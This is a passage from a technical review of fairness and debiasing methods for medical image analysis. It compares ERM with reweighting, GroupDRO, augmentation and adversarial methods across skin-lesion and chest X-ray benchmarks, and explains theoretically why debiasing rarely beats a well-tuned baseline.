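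The segmentation experiments used images of skin lesions from HAM10000 and scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 100% means a perfect match. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose foundation model, reached 84.5% for women and 82.7% for men without further training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these scores to 91.0% and 90.9%, which almost removed the gap.

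Two debiasing methods improved the fine-tuned model slightly for both sexes. Reweighting the loss by group gave 91.6% for each, and resampling gave 91.6% for women and 91.4% for men. A method that gives the groups separate parameters was worse than ordinary fine-tuning for both, at 89.6% and 88.2%. Reweighting meets the definition of fairness without harm. Resampling widened the gap between the sexes, but by less than a tenth of a point. Both improvements come from one dataset, on which ordinary fine-tuning had left a gap of only 0.1 points.

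Results for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are also weak. FairCLIP is a debiasing method for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. FairCLIP adds a training penalty that brings the distributions of image-text similarity scores closer together across groups. Its developers reported that it improved both performance and fairness in detecting glaucoma from eye scans and clinical notes. Bakker and Bernardy (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not reproduce these improvements on two datasets with either the official code or their own implementation. The penalty did reduce the distance between the distributions, but this did not make the classifier more accurate or fairer.

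### Thirteen methods against a tuned baseline

NH-Fair is the most demanding test of ERM as a baseline. Tan and colleagues allowed 100 to 200 hyperparameter searches for each method on each dataset and averaged the final results over five runs. The work took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

Two of the seven datasets are medical. HAM10000 has about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions, and Fitzpatrick17k has about 17,000 photographs of skin conditions. In both, the task is to separate malignant from benign conditions. The groups are patients below and above 60 in HAM10000, and lighter and darker skin types in Fitzpatrick17k. Of the other five datasets, four contain photographs of people, and the fifth is Waterbirds, which researchers made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds.

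The next table compares ERM with six of the 13 methods. RandAugment is the strong form of data augmentation. Bias Mimicking samples training examples so that group and diagnosis are uncorrelated. FSCL (fair supervised contrastive loss) trains the network to give similar internal features to images with the same diagnosis, even when the patients belong to different groups. MCDP penalises the largest local difference between the groups' score distributions. AUC is in per cent, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation over runs.

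| Method | HAM10000: AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.35 | 84.67 ± 2.02 | 4.11 | 89.74 | 88.39 ± 1.05 | 2.92 |
| RandAugment | 89.09 | 84.67 ± 3.29 | 4.99 | 91.29 | 90.15 ± 0.96 | 2.51 |
| Resampling | 87.75 | 84.77 ± 3.34 | 3.52 | 90.76 | 88.99 ± 1.95 | 3.62 |
| Bias Mimicking | 89.54 | 86.49 ± 1.49 | 3.04 | 91.02 | 89.93 ± 0.84 | 2.34 |
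| FSCL | 89.40 | 85.89 ± 3.15 | 3.71 | 90.71 | 89.77 ± 1.10 | 2.22 |
| MCDP | 82.96 | 80.29 ± 1.70 | 3.10 | 91.65 | 90.49 ± 0.81 | 2.87 |
| GroupDRO | 87.66 | 83.98 ± 3.00 | 4.98 | 90.72 | 90.06 ± 0.89 | 1.92 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that many debiasing methods do not reliably outperform a well-tuned ERM model. The results varied by dataset. On Fitzpatrick17k, 12 of the 13 methods had a higher mean worst-group AUC than ERM, although four of the 12 were ahead by less than 0.2 points. On HAM10000, nine methods had a lower mean worst-group AUC than ERM, RandAugment tied with it, and only resampling, Bias Mimicking and FSCL were higher.

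MCDP is the clearest example of the inconsistency. It had the highest worst-group AUC of any method on Fitzpatrick17k and the lowest on HAM10000, 4.4 points below ERM. Its gap on HAM10000 was still a point smaller than ERM's, because performance fell even further in the better-served group. Six methods had a smaller gap than ERM on that dataset, but three of them, including MCDP, also had a lower worst-group AUC and would look like improvements to a reader who checked only the gap.

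Every method on Fitzpatrick17k is compared with the same ERM result, so the twelve wins are not independent evidence. If that result happens to be low, almost every method will look better. One reason to suspect this is that ERM reached a worst-group AUC of 90.45 with AdamW, an optimiser outside the main search, and only MCDP scored higher. However, the debiasing methods might also have improved with AdamW.

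Bias Mimicking and FSCL deserve more attention than the overall conclusion gives them. Both beat ERM on overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the gap in both medical datasets, but both were worse than ERM on all three measures on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Someone who works only with skin images might reasonably give CelebA less weight and try these two methods first.

Still, two datasets are weak evidence for recommending them. On HAM10000, Bias Mimicking's worst-group AUC is 1.8 points higher than ERM's, but ERM's score has a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs. Chance could also explain why three methods (resampling, Bias Mimicking and FSCL) beat ERM on both datasets. If each of the 13 methods had an even chance of beating ERM on each dataset, and the results were independent, about three would beat it on both. On the third measure of fairness, equalised odds, Bias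 Mimicking and FSCL also did worse than ERM on HAM10000.

Results on Waterbirds poorly predicted results on skin lesions. Ten of the 13 methods had a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds, and the two best, OxonFair and deep feature reweighting (DFR), were ahead by about five points. OxonFair is a toolkit that adjusts a trained model's decisions, while DFR retrains only the last layer of an ERM model on data with groups of equal size. On HAM10000, both had a lower worst-group AUC than ERM. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct for than the subtler differences between groups of people, and they advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

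Improvements in validation often disappeared in testing. DFR appeared to benefit both groups on all seven validation sets, but it did so on only two of the test sets. FSCL appeared to benefit both groups on six validation sets and did so on four test sets. A comparison that reported validation results, or used the test data to choose models, would have made both methods look far more dependable.

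The medical part of NH-Fair has other limits. The HAM10000 test set is a random tenth of the dataset, about 1,000 images, and the roughly 140 malignant ones are split between two age groups. Grouping the three darkest skin types together can hide poor performance on the darkest one. The benchmark also splits each medical dataset at random, so it doesn't test how the methods would perform at another clinic. Where a dataset offered several attributes, Tan and colleagues concentrated on those with a clear gap, which gives debiasing methods more room to help than they might have with an attribute chosen at random.

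### The case for random augmentation

RandAugment was the most dependable alternative to ERM in NH-Fair. Its mean overall performance was higher than ERM's on all seven datasets, and its mean worst-group performance was higher on six and equal on HAM10000. It was also, by the benchmark's classification, the only method whose selected models benefited both groups on every test set. FSCL, the next best, did so on four. On Fitzpatrick17k, RandAugment raised overall AUC by 1.6 points and worst-group AUC by 1.8.

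In Tan and colleagues' results, the mean gap between groups was larger with augmentation than with ERM on five of the seven datasets, including HAM10000, and smaller only on Fitzpatrick17k and one collection of photographs. These figures do not support their claim that augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains". RandAugment mostly helped by improving the model for everyone, and the better-served group often gained slightly more. SWAD showed a similar pattern in *MEDFAIR*. Neither method uses group labels, and both may do well because they generalise better rather than because they correct bias.

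Augmentation also has practical advantages. One round of computation took an average of 59 seconds across four of the non-medical datasets, compared with 58 for ERM and 85 for LAFTR. Augmentation needs no information about patients' age, race or skin type, but it does require some knowledge of the images. Tan and colleagues removed colour changes from the usual procedure because they could disguise skin type or features that matter for the diagnosis.

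The size of this advantage in other studies would depend on their baseline. NH-Fair trained its ERM model with only horizontal flips, while *MEDFAIR* used more augmentation. Adding RandAugment to the *MEDFAIR* model would therefore probably bring a smaller benefit. For the same reason, a new debiasing method that uses strong augmentation should be compared with an ERM baseline that uses the same augmentation.

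Combining augmentation with a debiasing method gave mixed results. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, adding RandAugment to GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 91.4% to 92.2% and reduced the gap from 2.4 to 1.6 points. On HAM10000, adding RandAugment left GroupDRO's worst-group AUC at 84.0%. Augmentation raised MCDP from 80.3% to 84.4% on HAM10000, but that is only about the level of plain ERM.

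Tan and colleagues also tried CLIP on the two skin datasets without any training on the task. Its AUC was 52% on HAM10000, barely better than guessing, and 70% on Fitzpatrick17k. A debiased version, CLIP-SFID, had a gap of 2.2 points on HAM10000, about half of ERM's. But its AUC was only 53%, and a model that cannot recognise malignant lesions in any group will often have a small gap.

### Image reconstruction and segmentation in 2026

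Most of this evidence concerns classifiers that receive a finished image. Debiasing can also happen earlier, when a network reconstructs an image from a scanner's measurements. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) compares ordinary reconstruction networks with networks trained using reweighted sampling or a penalty based on equalised odds. It measures how the reconstructed images affect diagnosis and segmentation for different groups.

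The penalty did slightly better than reweighting for sex, age and race. Its largest effect was for sex, where it reduced bias by a median of 16.5%, which would shrink a gap of 0.050 to about 0.042. The effects varied with the disease and the attribute. On brain tumour scans, the penalty reduced segmentation bias for most attributes and models, with only a moderate effect on performance. These results are somewhat more encouraging than those for classifiers, but the improvements are again small and uneven.

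Segmentation also makes the comparison with ERM harder to interpret, because the score depends on the lesion's shape and size. In the skin images used by *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), lesions on darker skin tend to be smaller and to stand out less from the skin around them. If a model misses 100 pixels of a lesion and makes no other mistake, its Dice score is 95% for a lesion of 1,000 pixels but 80% for one of 300. Lesion size could therefore explain part of a gap in Dice between lighter and darker skin.

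## Why ERM is hard to beat when test data resemble training data

Most of the comparisons described so far used a same-distribution test, in which researchers split one dataset at random into training and test images. When a flexible network is trained on plenty of data, such a test often cannot show a gain over ERM, because the model with the lowest average loss may also be the best available model for each group.

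### When one model is best for every group

Let $\pi_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $R_g(f)$ the expected loss of model $f$ in that group. ERM approximates the model that minimises $\sum_g \pi_g R_g(f)$. This minimum can never be lower than the total from picking the best model separately for each group:

$$\min_f \sum_g \pi_g R_g(f)\;\ge\;\sum_g \pi_g \min_f R_g(f).$$

The two sides are equal if a single model attains the minimum in every group. Such a model exists if the image reveals the patient's group and the network is flexible enough to apply a different rule to each group. With cross-entropy loss, the best score for an image is the probability of disease given everything the image shows. If the image also shows the group, the same score is best for patients in that group.

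The trade-off between Model 1 and Model 2 in the earlier example then disappears. A network that can tell the groups apart can use Model 1's rule for group A and Model 2's rule for group B, which gives 8% errors in A and 14% in B. ERM and Balanced ERM both select this combined model over the other two, and GroupDRO cannot get a lower worst-group error by selecting either of those.

In this ideal case, no debiasing method can lower the expected loss of any group on data from the same distribution. The scores also rank the patients within each group as well as possible, so each group's AUC is at its maximum. A large gap between groups may remain because disease can be harder to see in some patients, and the only way to narrow it is to reduce performance for the better-served group.

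### What breaks the argument

The argument can fail if the image hides the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of disease $y$ for an image $x$ as a weighted average over groups $a$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x).$$

If the group can be identified from the image, $p(a\mid x)$ is 1 for the patient's own group and 0 for the others, so only that group's rule remains. If the image contains no information about the group, $p(a\mid x)$ is the group's share of the patients. Everyone then gets the same mixture of rules, in which the largest group's rule has the most weight.

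Suppose the scans of some patients show the same faint shadow. Of these patients, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. The disease is present in 20% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B. The table gives the best possible scores and the resulting cross-entropy losses.

| Training | Score in A | Score in B | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, group visible | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.673 |
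| ERM, group hidden | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.502 | 0.755 |
| Balanced ERM, group hidden | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.526 | 0.696 |

When the model cannot tell which group a patient belongs to, balancing helps group B but harms group A, so a test on data from the same distribution as the training data could show better worst-group performance. If the shadow indicated the same risk in both groups, hiding the group would make no difference.

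Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the image for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Each classifier's AUC measures subgroup separability.

| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | skin conditions | – | – | 0.891 |
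| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-rays | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Chest X-rays therefore come close to revealing the group, while retinal photographs reveal little about sex. Anyone planning a comparison can first train a classifier to predict the group from the images. A low AUC does not prove that the information is absent, because a small dataset, such as PAPILA with only 420 images, also limits the classifier.

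The argument can also fail when one group has too few training images, because it concerns expected losses in a population rather than losses on a finite sample. A network flexible enough to learn a separate rule for a small group may still learn it badly. Extra weight or extra images for the group could then help. Zhang and colleagues link the cases in which Balanced ERM beat ERM to this problem, citing earlier evidence that removing a group's chest X-rays from the training set often lowers performance for that group.

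A small share of the data does not always disadvantage a group, though. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied each group's share of the fine-tuning data in three datasets. Some groups did better with a larger share, but for age groups in MIMIC-CXR, a model fine-tuned only on one group performed no better on that group than a model fine-tuned without it. This would happen if the signs of disease were much the same at different ages, because the network could then learn the same rule from other patients and would depend less on the number of images from each group.

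Limited capacity is the remaining exception. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a more complex curve. The line must be wrong somewhere, and the weights on the data points determine where. A logistic regression on a few variables has this problem, and a linear classifier on the fixed features of a foundation model may have it too. In these cases a debiasing method can adjust the trade-off, but it may not find a better one.

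### Why removing group information cannot help

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) classify adversarial and disentanglement methods as fair representation learning. They prove that when training and test data have the same distribution, this approach cannot remove group information that ERM would have used without losing performance.

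They divide the image $X$ into disease features $X_Z$ and group features $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the pigmentation of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if $X_A$ doesn't help predict the label $Y$ once $X_Z$ is known. Data can be biased in this sense because a disease is more common in one group, because it looks different there (for example, because it is diagnosed later), or because annotators label the groups differently.

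The proof assumes that a properly trained ERM model keeps exactly the information that helps predict the label. Let $R_{\text{ERM}}$ be this model's internal features and $R_{\text{fair}}$ the features of a model trained to make them independent of the attribute $A$. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent.

Jones and colleagues define *effectiveness* as removing group information from the training data's features that ERM would have kept:

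$$I_{\text{train}}(A;R_{\text{ERM}})>I_{\text{train}}(A;R_{\text{fair}})=0.$$

They define *harmlessness* as keeping everything in the test images that helps predict the label:

$$I_{\text{test}}(Y;R_{\text{fair}})=I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_Z,X_A).$$

One lemma shows that removing group information from a model's internal features can be effective only if the training data are biased. With unbiased data, group features would not help predict the label, so a model trained with ERM would not use them. Its internal features would then contain no group information to remove.

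The other lemma shows that harmlessness requires unbiased test data. Features that are independent of the group can depend only on $X_Z$, so they cannot contain more information about the label than $X_Z$ does. The information in the whole image is

$$I(Y;X_Z,X_A)=I(Y;X_Z)+I(Y;X_A\mid X_Z).$$

The fair features can match this total only if the last term is zero, which is the definition of unbiased data. A method could therefore be both effective and harmless only if the training data were biased and the test data were unbiased, which is impossible when the two have the same distribution.

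In the faint-shadow example, ERM gives scores of 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B when the images reveal the group. If the group information is removed, the model has to give everyone 0.22, and the loss rises in both groups, from 0.500 to 0.502 in A and from 0.673 to 0.755 in B.

The proof's lemma on effectiveness assumes that features depending only on $X_Z$ contain no group information. But if a disease is more common in older patients, even a perfect disease detector reveals something about age. The conclusion still follows from a shorter argument. If the fair features keep all information relevant to the label, they determine the probability of disease, so this probability must also be independent of the group. An ERM model that keeps only this probability then has no group information to remove.

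The assumption about ERM is an idealisation that holds with unlimited data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an underfitted model, or one with too few training images, might rely on group features that don't help, and that removing them could make training more efficient. They doubt that this matters for high-capacity networks trained on large datasets. But half of the ten datasets in *MEDFAIR* contain 550 images or fewer, so medical researchers should not dismiss the possibility.

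The result also covers only methods that make internal features independent of the attribute, so it does not apply to resampling, GroupDRO, weight averaging or adjusted thresholds. It does not directly cover the adversarial method in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which requires independence only among patients with the same true label. It also gives no estimate of how much performance a method will lose.

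### The experiment on eleven dataset-attribute pairs

To test the prediction, Jones and colleagues compared an adversarial method with ERM on the same eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They split each dataset at random and trained ResNet-18 networks with five random seeds. In every combination, the adversarial method's mean accuracy was lower than ERM's or about the same for both groups. A version of the method that requires independence only within each diagnosis showed the same pattern.

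Accuracy fell most where subgroup separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when the attribute is hard to read from an image, its traces are mixed with the signs of disease, so removing those traces makes the diagnosis less accurate. The theory alone does not predict this pattern because it describes an ideal method that removes group information without disturbing anything else.

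The adversarial term was set strong enough that the second network could predict the group only about as well as by always guessing the more common one, which forced the method to remove group information. A benchmark that allowed much weaker settings would probably find smaller losses in performance, because the method would be closer to ERM. The experiment therefore tests the removal of group information more directly than a benchmark does, but it gives less evidence about how a well-tuned version would perform. The method did help in some experiments where the test data lacked a bias present in the training data.

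### How penalties level down

Penalising differences between groups can remove those differences, but it usually worsens performance for everyone. Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ for the adversarial method, MMDMatch and MeanMatch when predicting "No Finding" for patients of different ethnicities. Raising $\lambda$ from zero, the setting equivalent to Balanced ERM, did not improve overall discrimination or calibration for any group, and any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity.

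At large values of $\lambda$, the differences between groups in sensitivity, specificity and mean score went to zero, so the models achieved equalised odds, but AUC fell sharply and calibration error rose in every group. Selecting models by worst-group AUC favoured small values of $\lambda$, which left the gaps in place. The model selection rule can therefore determine whether the method looks ineffective or harmful.

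A model can move closer to equalised odds while performing worse for every group, because random guessing also satisfies equalised odds. Suppose a model detects 90% of diseased patients in one group and 80% in another. If coin flips replace half of its decisions, it detects 70% and 65%. The gap falls from ten points to five, while the model misses more disease in both groups.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) makes a similar point about error rates. One way to find the best model with equal error rates is to take the model with the lowest worst-group error and then artificially raise every other group's error to match. Skipping the second step gives a model that is at least as good for every group.

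### Fairness penalties on data the network already fits

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why penalties that work for simple models may fail in deep networks. They divide a group's expected error into noise $N$ (disagreement among possible labels for the same image), systematic error $B$ (the model's inability to fit the pattern), and variance $V$ (the additional error from learning on a limited sample). The gap between groups A and B is then

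$$\big|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\big|.$$

In a simple model, noise ($N$) and systematic error ($B$) dominate. Both appear in the training error, so a constraint on the training data can shift errors from one group to the other. A deep network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which makes $B$ close to zero. Zietlow and colleagues also set $N$ to zero, because most image datasets record only one label per image. The remaining gap between the groups is $|V_A-V_B|$, the difference in how well the model generalises to each.

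A penalty on the difference in training error between two groups is zero when the model makes no training errors in either, even if it makes twice as many mistakes on new patients from one group as from the other. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more data from the group on which the model performs worst, or using augmentation to make that group's images more varied.

This analysis applies less exactly to medical images than to photographs. An early tumour may be invisible on an X-ray, and radiologists can disagree, so $N$ is not zero. If diagnosis is inherently harder in older patients with several conditions, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, no training method can remove that part of the gap. Training in benchmarks also often stops before the network has fitted every image.

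Zietlow and colleagues tested their argument on CelebA's celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared oversampling, adversarial training, separate classifiers, penalties and two other existing methods against their own unmodified baselines. Averaged over 13 prediction tasks, every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes. Several still improved the usual fairness measures, which compare the groups only with each other.

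Their own method generates new training images by blending similar photographs. With 10,000 real images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the difference in sensitivity between the sexes grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points. The gain is tiny, but the method would have seemed harmful to a reader who looked only at the sensitivity difference. In a related test, RandAugment alone raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, and adding the generated images brought it to 90.3%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary augmentation, as it did in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues.

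The trade-off returned when Zietlow and colleagues defined groups by both sex and true label. A version of their method that favoured the worst-performing group raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. The group-by-group argument explains why the trade-off returned. A model can infer a person's sex from a photograph, but it cannot read off the true label, which it has to predict. It can therefore still shift errors from positive to negative cases.

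The same distinction helps explain why group balancing worked so well for Idrissi and colleagues, who defined groups by class and attribute together. Medical benchmarks usually define groups by the attribute alone, so balancing has less room to improve results. A large improvement for blond men in celebrity photographs is therefore weak evidence that the same method will help older patients in chest X-rays.

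### Whether levelling down is ever justified

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) discusses a system that predicts future lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. Developers could first reclassify some uncertain Black patients from low to high risk, which would cause more unnecessary scans but catch more cancers. Once further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, they could still narrow the gap by reclassifying white patients from high to low risk.

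Suppose the first change raises sensitivity for Black patients from 70% to 78%, while sensitivity for white patients is 85%. Lowering sensitivity for white patients to 78% would equalise the two groups, but it would mean missing 70 more cancers among every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, without finding any more in Black patients.

Fairness methods tend towards this result because most definitions of parity require two numbers to be equal without specifying how high they should be. A method also designed to preserve accuracy will change its least confident predictions in both groups, since these changes reduce accuracy the least. Raising the disadvantaged group all the way to the other group's level would require changing predictions made with higher confidence.

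Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced a milder form of the pattern using two common software toolkits on income and credit data. The toolkits achieved parity by improving results for one sex and worsening them for the other, whereas in CelebA both groups lost accuracy.

On most ethical views, equality has no value when it benefits nobody, though a strict egalitarian can disagree by holding that inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to reach an acceptable minimum, so neither has a reason to lower one group's care without helping another. Tan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from medical ethics, since sacrificing accuracy for equality conflicts with the duties to do good and avoid harm.

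Levelling down could still be defensible if equality brought some other benefit that outweighed the missed diagnoses. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this but find that fairness research rarely measures or reports the evidence needed to justify it. They propose instead setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%. Developers could then improve performance for a group below the minimum without having to worsen it for a group above it. The trade-off between missed disease and false alarms remains, so someone still has to choose the minimum and decide how many false alarms to accept to meet it.

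### Why reweighting loses force

Resampling, reweighting and GroupDRO change how much each group contributes to the loss. Changing these contributions has a strong effect when a model cannot classify every training image correctly, because it can shift errors from one group to another, but a network that classifies every training image correctly has no training errors to shift.

The loss does not reach exactly zero, so the weights might still seem to matter. Let $m$ be the margin of a correctly classified image, meaning how far its raw score lies on the right side of the decision boundary. For large $m$, the cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. Giving the image a weight $w$ changes this to

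$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 9, which would balance groups of 90% and 10%, has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. This is a large change when typical margins are 5 and a small one when they are 100. Without regularisation, training keeps increasing the margins, because scaling up the network's parameters continues to lower the loss.

Byrd and Lipton drew on a theoretical result for linear models trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. During training, the model's boundary gradually approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. That boundary depends only on where the nearest examples are, so weighting some examples more heavily or duplicating examples from a small group doesn't move it. Discarding images can move it, since that may remove some of the nearest examples.

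Byrd and Lipton then tested ordinary networks by training a classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most had no distinguishable effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first combines nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some random variation. Still, changing the weights clearly did not produce very different classifiers.

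Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyse this fading effect and extend the analysis to methods that adjust the weights during training. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their analysis finds that weights still affect generalisation when training stops after a limited number of steps, through the margin and through how well they match the training data to the target population.

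Early stopping therefore preserves some of the effect of weighting. So do batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, and an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the influence of a group's weight thus depends on the strength of the L2 penalty, which experimenters usually choose for other reasons.

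The networks in the medical benchmarks include batch normalisation, and Zhang and colleagues also stopped training early. The fading influence of the weights therefore only partly explains the weak results of reweighting and GroupDRO there. An experimenter can check how much this explanation applies by recording each group's training loss at the selected checkpoint. If the loss is close to zero in every group, the weights probably had little influence on the final model. If it is still high in one group, reweighting can have more effect.

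### Several sources of bias in one dataset

Zong and colleagues' explanation for their results concerns the data rather than the training. They say that each method targets one source of bias, while real datasets contain several. They list possible sources of bias for each dataset in *MEDFAIR*: groups of unequal size, unequal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, label errors and misleading correlations. Eight of the ten datasets have at least two of these problems, and both chest X-ray collections have three.

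The two exceptions are the brain scan datasets, whose only listed problem is misleading correlation. If the explanation is right, disentanglement methods should do well on them, but both are too small for a convincing test.

The proof by Jones and colleagues implies that mixed sources of bias are not the only obstacle for methods that try to beat ERM on a random split by removing group information. When an attribute helps predict the label in both training and test data, removing it lowers performance even if it is the dataset's only source of bias. The explanation by Zong and colleagues may be more useful for shifted tests, where debiasing methods also failed to beat ERM significantly and the same-distribution argument no longer applies.

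## When a debiasing method can beat ERM

The case for ERM depends on new patients resembling the training data and on the network having enough examples of every group. A debiasing method can beat ERM when one of these conditions fails in a way that the method addresses. The clearest example is a misleading pattern that appears in the training data but not in the test data. In experiments that control the source of bias, the gains can be large, but the largest occur under conditions that are rare in comparisons between patient groups.

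### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to find out which of their 20 algorithms help with which problem. They describe an image $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which show the disease, and an attribute $a$, such as the patient's sex or the presence of a pacemaker. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

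The fraction on the left measures the evidence from the signs of disease, which the framework assumes is the same everywhere. The middle fraction measures what the attribute adds to that evidence, and $P(y)$ is how common the label is. ERM learns all three from the training data, even if the middle fraction or $P(y)$ is different for new patients.

Suppose half of the training patients have a disease, and 87.5% of the diseased patients and 12.5% of the healthy ones have a pacemaker. On an X-ray whose signs of disease are completely ambiguous, the left fraction is 1. If the X-ray shows a pacemaker, the middle fraction is 0.875/0.5 = 1.75, and the model's score is 0.875. At a clinic where pacemakers are equally common in diseased and healthy patients, the correct score would be 0.5.

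The benchmark distinguishes four basic kinds of shift and classifies each dataset by its dominant kind. To find where in the network the problem lies, Yang and colleagues also rebalanced training separately for the last layer, which acts as the classifier, and for the layers that compute the features. The last two columns show the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Kind of shift | Difference between training and test data | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
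|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label only in training | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare only in training | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare only in training | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attributes | Some attributes are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM had already learned useful features, and the problem was only in how the last layer weighted them. Retraining that layer on balanced data takes little compute and captured most of the available gain. Attribute imbalance, in which some groups have few training images, is closer to the usual problem in patient data. Rebalancing the classifier did not help there, and rebalancing the features helped only slightly. Neither step helped with attributes missing from training. Pre-training on larger and more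 varied image collections consistently raised worst-group performance, so a developer may gain more from a better starting network than from a debiasing method.

These results come from the benchmark's hardest setting, where neither the training nor the validation data have attribute labels. Without these labels, methods such as GroupDRO balance the diagnoses instead of the groups. Adding attribute labels to the training data greatly improved methods that use them, including GroupDRO, but made no difference to ERM or JTT.

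The gain under class imbalance is also weak evidence of greater fairness between patients. Yang and colleagues define a group as a combination of a label and an attribute, so a model that misses a rare diagnosis has low worst-group accuracy even if it misses that diagnosis equally often for every value of the attribute. Rebalancing the diagnoses mainly changes $P(y)$, which has much the same effect as moving the decision threshold. The benchmark's largest gain on medical images, on CheXpert, comes partly from correcting class imbalance.

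### Why success on Waterbirds predicts little for patients

Debiasing methods do well on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are misleading. The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for ERM and four alternatives, again without attribute labels. CRT (classifier re-training) retrains the last layer on data with balanced labels. MIMICNotes contains clinical notes, and CXRMultisite contains chest X-rays with a strong spurious correlation.

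| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | GroupDRO | Resampling | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CXRMultisite | spurious correlation, both imbalances | 50.1 | 59.2 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| MIMICNotes | class imbalance | 80.4 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.1 |

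In the benchmark's main results, all 16 alternatives beat ERM on Waterbirds, but only focal loss beat it on MIMIC-CXR, by 68.7% to 68.6%. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. DFR gained 19.9 points on Waterbirds and lost 1.5 on MIMIC-CXR.

The subject of the images does not explain this difference, because several methods also beat ERM by about ten points on CXRMultisite. That collection resembles Waterbirds in structure, with one combination of label and attribute accounting for 88.5% of its training images and another for 0.2%. The corresponding shares are 73.0% and 1.2% in Waterbirds, but 22.6% and 2.6% in MIMIC-CXR.

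The strength of the correlation matters too. Yang and colleagues measure it with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. In the pacemaker example above, the result is 0.46. The data in *From Detection to Mitigation*, where an enlarged heart is somewhat more common in older patients, give about 0.005 for age and that diagnosis. Knowing a patient's age would barely improve the prediction, so a method that stops the model from relying on age has little to correct.

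The background in Waterbirds is also separate from the bird, so a network can ignore it without losing information about the species. Age, by contrast, changes the bones, heart and lungs, and the same parts of an X-ray can reveal both age and disease. Finally, a random split of a hospital's data leaves any misleading relationship in both the training and test sets, so relying on that relationship still helps ERM during testing.

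By the same reasoning, a Waterbirds result is more relevant to a model that may be relying on a scanner label, a chest drain or a hospital's image processing than to one that performs worse in a small age group.

### Biases injected one at a time

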